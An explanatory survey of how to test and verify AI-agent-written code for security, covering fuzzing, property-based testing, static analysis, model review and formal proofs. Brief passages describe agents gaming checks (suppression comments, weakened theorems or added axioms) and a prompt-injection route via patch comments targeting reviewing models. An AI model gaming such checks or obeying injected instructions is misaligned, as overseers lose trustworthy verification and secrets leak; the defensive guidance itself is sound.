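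On four of the seven programs, at least one version of Gentoo reached significantly more branches than the human generator. The largest gain, 148%, was on a program for the BZip2 compression format, where the human generator produced only random bytes and the agents' generators produced properly structured files. On BCEL, which reads compiled Java code, the agents' generators reached 54% fewer branches than the human generator because they assembled files byte by byte, and BCEL rejected many of them early. The human generator used BCEL's own functions for building valid files, which the agents had access to but never used.

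Coverage guidance improved the human generators' results by 40% on average. For the agents' generators, the average change was between −0.1% and 2.0% and was never statistically significant. If most inputs are already valid and varied, mutating them adds little. A generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, depending on the version of Gentoo, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time. However, Vikram and Padhye measured how many branches the inputs reached, not how many bugs they found, and a program can be vulnerable on branches that every test reaches, as the importer shows.

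In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) measured bugs in a model's solutions to 96 programming puzzles, using 12 different prompts for each puzzle. Six of the prompts were written to encourage mistakes, such as an inefficient method or a number type that is too small. For each program, SAFuzz has a language model write a harness, which is code that turns the fuzzer's data into valid inputs and passes them to the program. The harness also checks for crashes, timeouts, different outputs for the same input, and signs that a number has overflowed.

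SAFuzz found 226 (67.3%) of the 336 buggy programs in its test set. It saved time by fuzzing only the programs it predicted were risky. Fuzzing every program equally found 245 (72.9%) but took 336 minutes instead of 141. Unit tests written by a language model found only 163, but running them before SAFuzz raised the total to 267 (79.5%) because they checked for wrong answers. These percentages probably don't apply to ordinary software, since the programs were short puzzle solutions and many of the bugs were planted.

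A badly written harness can also cause false alarms. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for a video library that sometimes declared an image as one format but reserved the amount of memory needed for another. The library crashed deep inside its own code, but the mistake was in the harness. Of the crashes that three earlier systems reported as library bugs, between 94% and 99.7% were false alarms.

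FuzzAgent reduces the problem by having an agent examine the values in memory at the time of the crash and look up the library's rules for using them. In tests on 20 C and C++ libraries, it reported 128 bugs, of which 102 were real. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them. The agents did all the setup, at an average cost of $3.17 per library.

### Agents that write the properties

Property-based testing has never been as popular as ordinary testing, largely because useful properties are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used Claude Opus 4.1 to find them. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, looked for claims it could test, and wrote tests in Hypothesis. It found, for example, that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative random numbers when it was supposed to return only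 non-negative ones. The maintainers accepted a fix.

The agent produced 984 bug reports. After excluding the lowest-scoring fifth, the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. The two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. Of the 21 reports that a model ranked highest, 18 were valid. Each report cost $5.56, so a valid bug cost about $10.

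Many false alarms happen because the agent has to guess what the code is meant to do. The agent expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary because of its name, but the maintainers had never intended it to. Missing a real bug is worse for security. This can happen when the agent derives the properties it tests from code that is consistently wrong, since every test will then pass.

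In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried starting from the specification instead. They compared two methods on 25 web applications that agents had built from written requirements. In one, Claude Opus 5 had to write the properties to test from the requirements before it could open the code. In the other, adapted from Maaz and colleagues, it saw only the code.

| | Requirements first | Code only |
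|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Probable bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |

The two methods together found 169 probable bugs, only 70 of which they had in common. Starting from the code was better at finding malformed inputs that crashed the server, while starting from the requirements was better at finding features that went wrong after a particular sequence of events. In a photo-sharing application, for example, anyone should be able to follow a public account immediately. The test tried this after six different histories between two users, and one failed. In that case, the first user had asked to follow the second while the second user's account was still private, and a new attempt after the account became public stayed pending.

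A bug that both methods found shows why the source of the rule matters. A chat application checked in two places whether one member could remove another. When the members had equal rank, one check allowed the removal, as the requirements specified, and the other refused it. The agent that had seen only the code noticed the disagreement but proposed changing the correct check to match the wrong one. In an access rule like the one for support staff, the same kind of fix could give access to people who shouldn't have it.

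A separate Claude Opus 5 agent decided which failures were bugs, but people checked 25 of them and agreed with it every time. The two methods also had different prompts, so the requirements may not explain the whole difference in results. The methods are different enough that a team with a good specification would benefit from using both.

### What a clean run supports

How much a clean run shows depends on how long the test ran, which inputs it used, and which failures it could detect.

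In the SAFuzz experiment, the number of bugs found rose quickly and then levelled off after about 100 minutes of total fuzzing. The harnesses missed many remaining bugs because they couldn't recognise them or didn't produce the inputs that trigger them. Testers often stop when a fuzzer no longer reaches new code. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the lack of new code shows only that this set-up has little left to find.

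A clean result from the importer check applies only to the kinds of archives its generator makes. If 10,000 runs cause no write outside the folder, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 archives from that generator would cause one. That bound holds for the version that bans `..` but accepts `/app/settings.py`, yet that version is still vulnerable. The rule doesn't apply in the same way to coverage-guided fuzzing, because each input depends on what code earlier inputs reached.

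A harness can also restrict the inputs in less visible ways. Lyu and colleagues describe one for the compression library zlib that successfully calls the main compression function but never sets an optional file header. The code that handles the header never runs, however many inputs the fuzzer tries, so a report that the harness reached the compression function would be accurate but misleading.

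A test can run faulty code without revealing the fault. PiunikaWeb (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years, although automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, serious vulnerabilities also remain in some projects that have spent years in OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects.

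A clean result is much more useful with a description of the test. For the importer, the tester could write: "On Linux, this version wrote nothing outside the documents folder in 10,000 archives whose entry names combined `..` with ordinary file and folder names. We did not test absolute paths or symbolic links." Another developer can then see what to try next. After an agent edits the importer, the tester needs to run the check again.

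The tester should also confirm that the test can fail, most simply by running it on the original importer, which has no path check. If 10,000 archives pass there too, the test is faulty. The generator may be producing only invalid archives, which the importer rejects, or the test may be looking in the wrong folder.

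## Checking code without running it

A test run of the importer covers only the archives that somebody uploads or a generator produces. But the same line builds the file path for every archive, and a careful reader can see that nothing keeps that path inside the documents folder. Examining code can therefore reveal a flaw before anyone has found an input that triggers it. It can also raise a false alarm when code looks dangerous but no dangerous value ever reaches it.

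### Following untrusted data

Static analysis tools examine code automatically. The simplest search for suspicious patterns, such as calls to functions with a bad security record. More advanced tools follow data through the program. Suppose an agent adds a search box to the company's document site:

```python
def search_page(request, user):
    term = request.args["q"]
    return run_search(user.id, term)

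def run_search(user_id, term):
    sql = f"SELECT title FROM documents WHERE owner = {user_id} AND title LIKE '%{term}%'"
    return db.execute(sql)
```

The tool has a list of sources, where outsiders' data enters a program, and a list of sinks, where such data can do harm. It works through the code like this:

1. `request.args` is a source, so the tool marks `term` as untrusted.
2. `search_page` passes `term` to `run_search`, and the mark goes with it.
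3. `sql` contains `term`, so the tool marks `sql` as untrusted too.
4. `db.execute` is a sink, so the tool reports a possible SQL injection, usually with the whole path from source to sink.

The warning is correct. If customer number 7 searches for `' OR 1=1 --`, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT title FROM documents WHERE owner = 7 AND title LIKE '%' OR 1=1 --%'
```

The database ignores everything after `--`, and `1=1` is true for every row, so the page lists every customer's documents. A test that searches for "march" would never reveal this. The usual repair sends the search term separately, so that the database never interprets it as part of the command:

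```python
sql = "SELECT title FROM documents WHERE owner = ? AND title LIKE ?"
return db.execute(sql, (user_id, f"%{term}%"))
```

Now suppose the agent also lets users choose how to sort the results:

```python
order = request.args["order"]
if order not in ("title", "date"):
    order = "title"
sql += " ORDER BY " + order
```

Untrusted data still seems to flow into the command, but the `if` allows only two harmless words through. A tool that doesn't account for this check will raise a false alarm.

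Tools miss flaws mostly because their lists are incomplete or they lose track of data as it moves through the program. If a company reads form data through its own function, `get_field()`, the tool won't treat the result as untrusted until someone adds that function to the list of sources. Tools also often lose track of a value when one page saves it in the database and another page later inserts it into a command.

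Tracing can't detect a missing rule. If the agent had left `owner = ? AND` out of the repaired query, every customer could search everyone's documents, but the tool would report nothing because there would be no injection. The flawed `can_open` function, which lets the whole support team read a customer's files, would pass for the same reason.

Every tool that checks code without running it must miss some flaws, raise some false alarms, or leave some cases undecided. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will finish. Similar reasoning shows that no tool can decide, for every program, whether untrusted data reaches a particular line.

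### Why most warnings can be false

Even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms if real flaws are rare. Take 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain an injection flaw. Suppose that the tool detects 75% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound changes. It then gives 15 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so

P(flaw | warning) = 15 / (15 + 98) ≈ 13%.

These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the 11.4% of flagged samples that Chen and colleagues judged definitely vulnerable. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise the share of correct warnings to about 43%. Improving detection from 75% to 100% would raise it only to 17%. Developers stop reading warnings from a tool that is usually wrong, so tool makers often accept missed flaws in exchange for fewer false alarms.

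Agents can investigate warnings much more cheaply than people can. But many scanners let a comment switch off a rule for a particular line, and an agent told to clear all the warnings may add such comments, so someone needs to check them too.

### What scanners report about AI-written code

Warning counts can mislead. Improta and colleagues compared human-written functions with versions written by older models. Pylint, a tool that checks Python for likely mistakes and poor style, gave 429,247 warnings about the human code and 185,110 about the OpenAI model's. But 202,259 of the human warnings came from one rule against using parts of a class marked as internal by a leading underscore. Experienced programmers often use these parts on purpose. Without that rule, the human total falls to about 227,000, much closer to the model's.

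The security warnings are more informative because their types differ so much between people and models. In Python, Semgrep gave 13,419 warnings of operating-system command injection for the OpenAI model's code and 2,243 for human code. In C, human code had 29,164 warnings of classic buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, while the models had between 14,231 and 22,454 each. Code from all three models had more warnings than human code about race conditions, where an attacker changes something after the program checks it and before the program uses it.

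For path traversal, the importer's flaw, Semgrep gave 14 warnings for Java code written by people and 4 for Qwen2.5-Coder's, but 2,886 for the OpenAI model's and 3,738 for DeepSeek-Coder's. The gap between models probably reflects a few coding patterns repeated thousands of times. Because the researchers scanned single functions, Semgrep couldn't determine where a file name came from or whether other code had already checked it.

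Broken code can also look safe, because Semgrep can't find flaws in code it can't parse. Semgrep flagged 6.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C functions and 8.9% of the human ones, but 16% of the model's attempts were empty or malformed, compared with 4% of the human functions. Without them, the rates are about 8.0% for the model and 9.3% for people, which narrows the gap from 2.2 percentage points to about 1.3.

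The data don't support scanning only complicated code to save effort. After accounting for code length, Improta and colleagues found no measure of complexity or style that had a correlation above 0.21 with the number of security warnings, for any author or language.

For code by agents, Chen and colleagues' hand-checked sample is more relevant, but it covers only C and C++ projects.

### Secrets and packages

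Some static checks look for narrower problems and need no understanding of what the program does. A secret scanner looks for passwords and keys that someone has left in the code. It recognises many of them by their format, because some services start every key with the same few letters. For the rest, it can measure how random a string looks. If p(c) is the share of a string's characters that are c, the entropy per character is

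H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

A 32-character key that uses each of the sixteen hexadecimal digits twice has an entropy of 4 bits per character, while the string `passwordpassword` has 2.75. A scanner with a threshold of 3.5 would flag the key and miss the password. It would also flag most Git commit hashes, which are harmless but look just as random as the key.

Semgrep gave 784 warnings about hard-coded credentials in Java code written by people, 901 in Qwen2.5-Coder's and 5,199 in DeepSeek-Coder's. The owner of a leaked key has to revoke it, because deleting it from the current version leaves it in the project's history. Secret scanners can't detect code that will leak a secret later. When six agents made the tool syft print its users' signing password, the code contained no password for a scanner to find.

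Agents also choose packages, the libraries that a program downloads. OWASP warns that AI tools frequently suggest package names that don't exist, and that attackers watch for these names and register malicious packages under them. Suppose an agent invents a package called `safe-unzip-py` and adds it to the importer. The installation fails, making the mistake obvious, unless an attacker has registered that name. In that case, the malicious package can run its own code while it installs, with the agent's permissions, before anyone has seen the patch.

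Confirming that a package exists rules out only the harmless case, where it doesn't, and the check has to happen before installation. OWASP recommends being suspicious of packages that are less than 30 days old, have very few downloads, or have a single maintainer with no other packages. A small program can enforce a minimum age before each install, and a company can go further by allowing only packages from an approved list. These rules will block some good new packages, but this does little harm because the agent can usually manage without them.

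A model may also suggest a version of a genuine package that was current when the model was trained but now has known vulnerabilities. Tools such as `npm audit` and `cargo audit` compare a project's packages with public lists of vulnerabilities, and OWASP advises running them on every list of packages that an AI produces. It also recommends scanning patches for invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text, because these can make the code a reviewer sees differ from the code the computer runs.

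### What human reviewers catch

Human reviewers notice problems that can't be written as a test or a scanner rule, such as a design that will be hard to extend. But whether a patch passes review depends a good deal on who reviews it and when. In METR's merge study, maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

METR didn't measure how many vulnerabilities reviewers miss. To measure that, researchers would have to give reviewers a mix of sound patches and patches with known flaws, without telling them which were which.

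Missing code is harder to notice than wrong code. Each of the vulnerable importer's seven lines does something sensible, so a reviewer who asks whether each line is right will probably approve them all. It is more useful to ask who controls each value. Whoever made the archive controls `entry.filename`, and a reviewer can then ask what happens if that person chooses a hostile name. Static analysis tools trace values the same way, but a person can also ask whether the search results should include other customers' documents.

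To keep reviewers from missing edits outside the requested change, OWASP suggests automatic alerts when a patch changes tests, package lists or build settings, and rules that require a particular person to approve changes to sensitive files. It also advises checking tests for deleted cases, exact comparisons weakened into checks that a value exists, and mocks that replace the component being tested. This guidance is based on practitioners' experience rather than an experiment, but each item is easy to automate.

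Developers may also trust AI-written code too much. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2023) found that people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people who didn't, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was an early OpenAI model that suggested code for people to accept or edit. Later benchmarks confirm that agents often write insecure code when nobody mentions security, but they didn't measure anyone's confidence in that code. Developers now approve whole patches they had no part in writing, which could make them more trusting or more suspicious.

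### How well a second model reviews the first

Models can now find real vulnerabilities in large amounts of code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects, and that the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May 22, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, a far better rate than Chen and colleagues found for Semgrep.

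Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. If they were as reliable as the reviewed ones, about 1,900 would be false alarms, but there could be more, because the firms may have reviewed the most convincing ones first. The project's maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws. Even accurate reports can arrive faster than people can act on them.

The 90.8% also doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. It comes from a search of large, old codebases, which contain many vulnerabilities. A model that reviews every small patch will mostly be checking sound code, so the arithmetic that makes most static analysis warnings false applies to it too.

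The evidence on reviewing agents' own work is more mixed. Automated review might have caught a third of the bugs behind claude.ai's past failures, but four rounds of auditing missed the eleven dead options in `less`. Sharma's agents solved slightly fewer issues with a second model's feedback than without it. A reviewer's false alarm can do harm if the agent changes correct code in response.

Category Labs, which works on software for the Monad blockchain, found that leading models often missed bugs when asked to review its C++ code, but found them when asked to construct a mathematical proof that the code was correct (Backlist, *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client*, 2026). A proof has to cover every case, including awkward ones that a reviewer can overlook.

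More elaborate methods aren't always better, though. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, usually without crashing. The simplest methods worked best. This is encouraging for a team without its own researchers, because a direct request to look for broken rules is easy to add to a review.

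A reviewer can make the same mistakes as the writer. If the same model reviews `can_open`, it may read "they" as the whole support team, just as it did when writing the function. Models differ in which tasks they complete securely, which is a reason to use another company's model as the reviewer. A different model can still make the same mistake, though, and all six agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark printed syft's password. But spotting a flaw in finished code may be easier than avoiding it while writing, and the benchmark didn't test whether the six models would have flagged the problem in one another's code.

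The reviewer should get the developer's original request and the patch, but preferably not the summary from the agent that wrote the code. For the importer, that agent would truthfully report that the code imports every document and passes all tests, which would draw the reviewer's attention away from the problem.

Reviewing models can also be attacked. OWASP notes that someone outside the project can submit a patch containing instructions for the reviewing model, for instance in a comment. If the model has access to the company's passwords, the instructions might get it to reveal them. OWASP recommends giving review agents as few permissions as possible, and doesn't accept an AI's approval in place of a person's.

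### What a proof involves

Scanners and reviewers can find flaws, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. Formal verification aims for a stronger result, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers.

A small example is a function that looks for the first zero in a list of numbers. C programs do something similar all the time, because C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte. If there is no zero, a careless version runs past the end of the list and reads whatever is in the memory beyond it. Here is a careful version in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification:

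```dafny
method FindZero(data: array<int>) returns (i: int)
  ensures 0 <= i <= data.Length
{
  i := 0;
  while i < data.Length && data[i] != 0
    invariant 0 <= i <= data.Length
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is part of the specification and limits the result. Dafny also has a built-in requirement that every read stay inside the array. The program reads `data[i]`, so the proof must show that 0 ≤ i < n whenever that read happens, where n is the array's length.

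The `invariant` line makes this possible. It states a fact that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop, and the proof has three steps:

1. The fact holds at the start, because i = 0 and no array has a negative length.
2. Each pass preserves it. The program enters the loop body only if i < n, so after adding 1, i is still at most n.
3. The read is safe. The program evaluates `data[i]` only after finding that i < n, and the invariant guarantees that i ≥ 0.

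Together these steps cover arrays of every length with any contents. No one has to run the function.

If an agent swaps the two conditions and writes `data[i] != 0 && i < data.Length`, the program reads `data[i]` when the only known fact is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. This allows i = n, one position past the end, so step 3 fails and Dafny rejects the program. The bug is real, because an array without a zero would cause that read, but any test whose array contains a zero would pass with either version.

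Dafny translates steps like these into logical formulas and has an automatic solver check them. The solver often needs invariants and other annotations, as Dafny (2025) explains, and most developers have never learned to write them. For larger proofs, people usually use a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean. A person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

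Separating proof writing from proof checking suits language models well, because the kernel will reject every wrong proof, however many a model tries. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for these models because their made-up steps do no damage. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. An agent could get a proof accepted by weakening the theorem or by adding an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. For this reason, the Ethereum Foundation began by listing everything the proofs assumed when it audited published proofs about SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. A team using an agent to write proofs has to lock the specification, as it would lock a test file, and check the list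 of axioms.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the standard example of how much work formal verification used to take. In its 2025 summary, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Few companies could justify that much work for ordinary software.

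In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which took a few weeks.

The researchers started from fuzz tests that already existed in OSS-Fuzz. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes a block of data to some part of the library. The researchers turned the fuzzer's check for crashes into a theorem, that the program will not crash whatever the block contains, and Claude wrote the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope:

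| Part of the claim | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in the 123 libraries |
| Inputs | Every input smaller than 64 MB |
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Program | A single-threaded program, compiled for RISC-V processors, with all its libraries built in |
| Environment | A mathematical model of Linux and the processor, with a fixed amount of memory |
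| Checker | The Rocq kernel |

These theorems cover every input smaller than 64 MB. A fuzzer could try only a negligible fraction of those inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. That is 900 times as many as for seL4. Nobody could read them, but nobody needs to, because the proof assistant's kernel checks them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions was about 600,000 lines long.

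Trying to write proofs also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library before it could prove anything, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so a company still running the old one gets no guarantee.

The seL4 proof showed that the kernel's code does everything its specification describes, whereas the theorems for most of the 123 libraries show only that the code doesn't crash. An image library could satisfy such a theorem and still produce the wrong images. For one component, Claude proved something closer to the seL4 result, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib follows the format's official definition.

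### What the no-crash proofs leave out

The proofs don't cover functions that no fuzz test reaches, and a library usually has some. OpenNET also lists problems with multiple threads, libraries that a program loads while it runs, and faulty hardware. Many servers depend on multiple threads and on libraries loaded this way.

The proofs describe the compiled RISC-V program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But most servers use x86 processors and most phones use ARM. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces a different program, which needs its own proof.

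Other groups have begun to fill this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that the security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published one to cover the full behaviour of a Linux program on 64-bit x86. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V.

In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal, for ARM processors. They proved much more than the absence of crashes, including a theorem about forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys can't read earlier messages. The researchers connected such guarantees to the compiled program without changing it. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, and people guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

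Those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that Lean cannot check, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. The proof itself is 250 times longer, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully, and an error in them could make a theorem true but useless.

A no-crash theorem wouldn't help with the zip importer at all. When the original importer overwrites `settings.py`, it exits normally.

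### A proof is only as good as its specification

`FindZero` has a weak specification. The `ensures` line requires only that the result lie between 0 and n, so a function that always returns 0 would satisfy it. To describe the first zero properly, the specification needs two more conditions:

- no position before i contains a zero, and
- either i = n or position i contains a zero.

A function that always returns 0 fails the second condition for an array such as [5, 0]. A good way to test a specification is to try to satisfy it with an obviously wrong program. If the program passes, it shows what the specification is missing. This is mutation testing with the specification in place of the test suite.

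The same problem affects security rules. If the agent that misread the support staff request had also written the specification, it might have stated that an employee can open a customer's documents exactly when the employee works in support and the customer has an open ticket. Its code satisfies that specification, so the kernel would accept the proof even though Priya could still read Dana's files.

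*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate part of Anthropic's software into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 patches that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not evidence that the software is now correct, because the model also chose what to prove. They argue that the hard part is now writing specifications rather than proofs. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with writing specifications, but the `can_open` example supports their point.

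Some projects test their specifications by running them. Alongside the library proofs, Anthropic's project produced an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To check that the description matched real Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 exceptions were known edge cases.

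In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) similarly had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A function passed only after a second agent had checked the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

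One example shows how a proof can depend on an assumption. A function calculates how many numbers are in a range, such as 0 to 10 in steps of 2, and every proof about it assumes that the step isn't zero. The original C code makes the same assumption. This is fine as long as all code that calls the function rules out a step of zero first, but the proofs about the function don't establish that.

### Whether models write adequate specifications

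Models have improved quickly at the mechanical part of writing Lean code. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced code that compiled for only 12.5% of the 113 tasks in the VeriBench benchmark, according to *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025). Code that compiles is well formed, but it may not state or prove anything useful.

CLEVER, another benchmark in Lean, directly tests whether a model can write specifications. The model gets an English description of a small program and must write a formal specification that is provably equivalent to one written by people. It must then write the program and prove that the program meets the specification. Claude Code achieved high success rates at both tasks, according to ScienceToStartup.

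These are small, self-contained problems whose descriptions leave little doubt about the intended behaviour. Ordinary software has no reference specification to compare with, and the hard part is often identifying a requirement that nobody mentioned. An agent that omits password protection from its code will probably also omit the theorem that would require it.

Writing a specification can be worthwhile for someone who knows the system well, even without a finished proof. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes the Monad blockchain's rule that any transaction it accepts must be able to pay its fees when it runs. An exception lets some accounts spend from their reserves, so it isn't obvious that the rule always holds. Proving it for a model of the system took four person-weeks in July 2025. Category Labs now expects agents to do more than 95% of such a proof, but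 people still had to decide that this was the rule that mattered.

The importer's rule is simply that no archive may cause a write outside the documents folder. Proving that the importer follows it also requires a mathematical model of the server's file system. Suppose the model includes files and folders but not symbolic links, and the importer checks only the text of each path. The proof could be valid for that model, but if the real documents folder contains a link called `old` that leads to the company's backups, the importer will write an archive entry named `old/march.txt` into the backups. Importing that archive on a copy of the real server would reveal the mistake.

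## What to check before giving an agent security work

"Security work" can mean writing new security-sensitive code, such as a login page, or finding and fixing vulnerabilities in existing code. Nobody has attacked new code yet, so someone has to think of possible attacks to check it against. A vulnerability report usually includes an attack, or enough detail to build one. The checker can start with that attack, but the agent may write a fix that blocks only that attack and leaves the underlying vulnerability open to others.

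Finding flaws is less risky than fixing them. A false report wastes someone's time, but a bad fix changes the program and may convince people the flaw is gone.

### What the published guidance recommends

OWASP, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, in AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, have all published advice on using coding agents. They agree that an agent's statement that it has finished isn't enough, that agents should work in an isolated environment with limited permissions, and that automatic checks should run on what they produce. They differ on how much a person has to do:

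| Question | OWASP | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the security tests? | A person, for login, access control, input checks and cryptography | One Claude session can write tests for another session's code | A tool can generate property-based tests from the specification |
| Who reviews the patch? | A person | A fresh session that sees only the patch and the criteria | A different model where practical, then usually a person |
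| Must a person approve it? | Always | The guide describes ways to let Claude finish unattended | For most changes, especially security-sensitive ones |

AWS argues that sending every change to a person leads reviewers to approve by reflex. Anthropic thinks the same happens with permission prompts, and that users click through them by the tenth one. OWASP's rule is safer if reviewers read the patches, but no published experiment seems to have measured how many vulnerabilities such approvals stop.

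Some of the other advice has better support. A security reminder in the prompt helped most of the models Wu and colleagues tested, which partly supports AWS's advice to give agents standing security instructions. Sharma's results support the automatic checks that all three recommend. The evidence for using a different model as reviewer is still indirect.

Anthropic also advises developers to ask for evidence, such as the command Claude ran and its output, because reading this is faster than repeating the check. That is sensible for ordinary features, but for security work a team should rerun the check, since the agent chose both the command and what to show.

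A Stop hook in Anthropic's Claude Code runs a script and keeps the agent working until the script either passes or fails eight times in a row. The agent can therefore stop while the script is still failing, so any check that the code must pass also has to be able to block the merge.

### Which checks can find which weaknesses

A team can use many checks and still have none that could detect the flaw it is most worried about.

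| Weakness | Checks that can detect it | Checks that usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Fuzzing with sanitizers; a proof of memory safety | Ordinary tests, because a bad read often causes no crash |
| Injection | Tracing untrusted data to dangerous calls; hostile inputs, with a check for their effects | Fuzzing that looks only for crashes |
| File paths | Hostile file names, with a check for changes outside the folder | Sanitizers; line coverage; a no-crash proof |
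| Access control | Tests of who can open what, based on a written policy | Data tracing; fuzzing for crashes; tests based on the code's own rule |
| Data exposure | Searching all output and logs for a planted secret | Secret scanners, which look for secrets already in the code |
| Cryptography | Published test values; altered messages and signatures; expert review | Tests that encrypt a message and decrypt it again |

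Testing with a planted secret would probably have caught the leak in syft, where all six models exposed the signing key's password. The tester sets the password to something like `zebra-7719-canary`, uses every feature that produces output, and searches the output for that string.

Cryptography is hard to test because broken code can look as if it works. A program that encrypts every message with the key `0000` will decrypt them all correctly. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, that let anyone forge a certain type of digital signature by setting both of its numbers to zero. Testing that valid signatures are accepted would not reveal this flaw. An agent should normally call an established library instead of writing its own cryptography, although established libraries have flaws too.

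### Delegating a password-reset page

Suppose the company with the document site wants customers to be able to reset forgotten passwords. A customer enters an email address, receives a link containing a secret token, and uses it to choose a new password. Before giving this to an agent, the developer writes down who may do what:

- Anyone may request a link for any address. The reply must not reveal whether that address has an account.
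- Only someone with the newest link may set a password, once, within 30 minutes, and only for the account it belongs to.
- A successful reset ends all existing sessions on that account.
- The token appears in the email and nowhere else, including the server's logs.

AWS suggests a fixed sentence form for these rules, such as "WHEN a customer requests a second link, THE SYSTEM SHALL reject the first." For bug fixes, it also recommends listing behaviour that must not change, which is useful here too because ordinary logins and other customers' sessions should work as before.

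The developer then goes through the rules and asks how someone might break each one.

| Misuse case | Required result |
|---|---|
| Use a link twice | The second attempt fails |
| Use a link after 31 minutes | It fails |
| Request two links and use the older one | It fails |
| Send two resets with the same link at the same moment | Exactly one succeeds |
| Use Eli's link but name Dana's account in the request | Dana's password doesn't change |
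| Request a link for an address with no account | The reply is the same as for a real account |
| Request a link while giving a false site name | The email still links to the company's site |
| Keep using a session opened before the reset | The session has ended |

The false site name is the least obvious case. Every web request includes the name of the site it is for, and some programs use that name to build links. An attacker can request a password reset for Dana with `attacker.example` as the site name. Dana then gets a genuine email from the company, but its link leads to the attacker's server, and clicking it sends the token to the attacker.

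The tests come next, before any code exists. A person should write them or, if another agent writes them, at least check every expected result against the rules. The suite also needs a test that an ordinary reset succeeds, because a page that refuses everything would pass most of the misuse cases. The coding agent can see some of these tests but can't edit any of them.

The prompt lists the files the agent may change, and the reviewer gets an automatic alert if the patch touches anything else, such as the login code or the list of packages. A strict line limit would be a mistake here because security checks add lines to the code.

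Suppose the agent returns this:

```python
def reset(token, new_password):
    link = find_link(hash_token(token))
    if link is None or link.used or link.expires < now():
        raise InvalidLink()
    set_password(link.user, new_password)
    end_sessions(link.user)
    link.mark_used()
```

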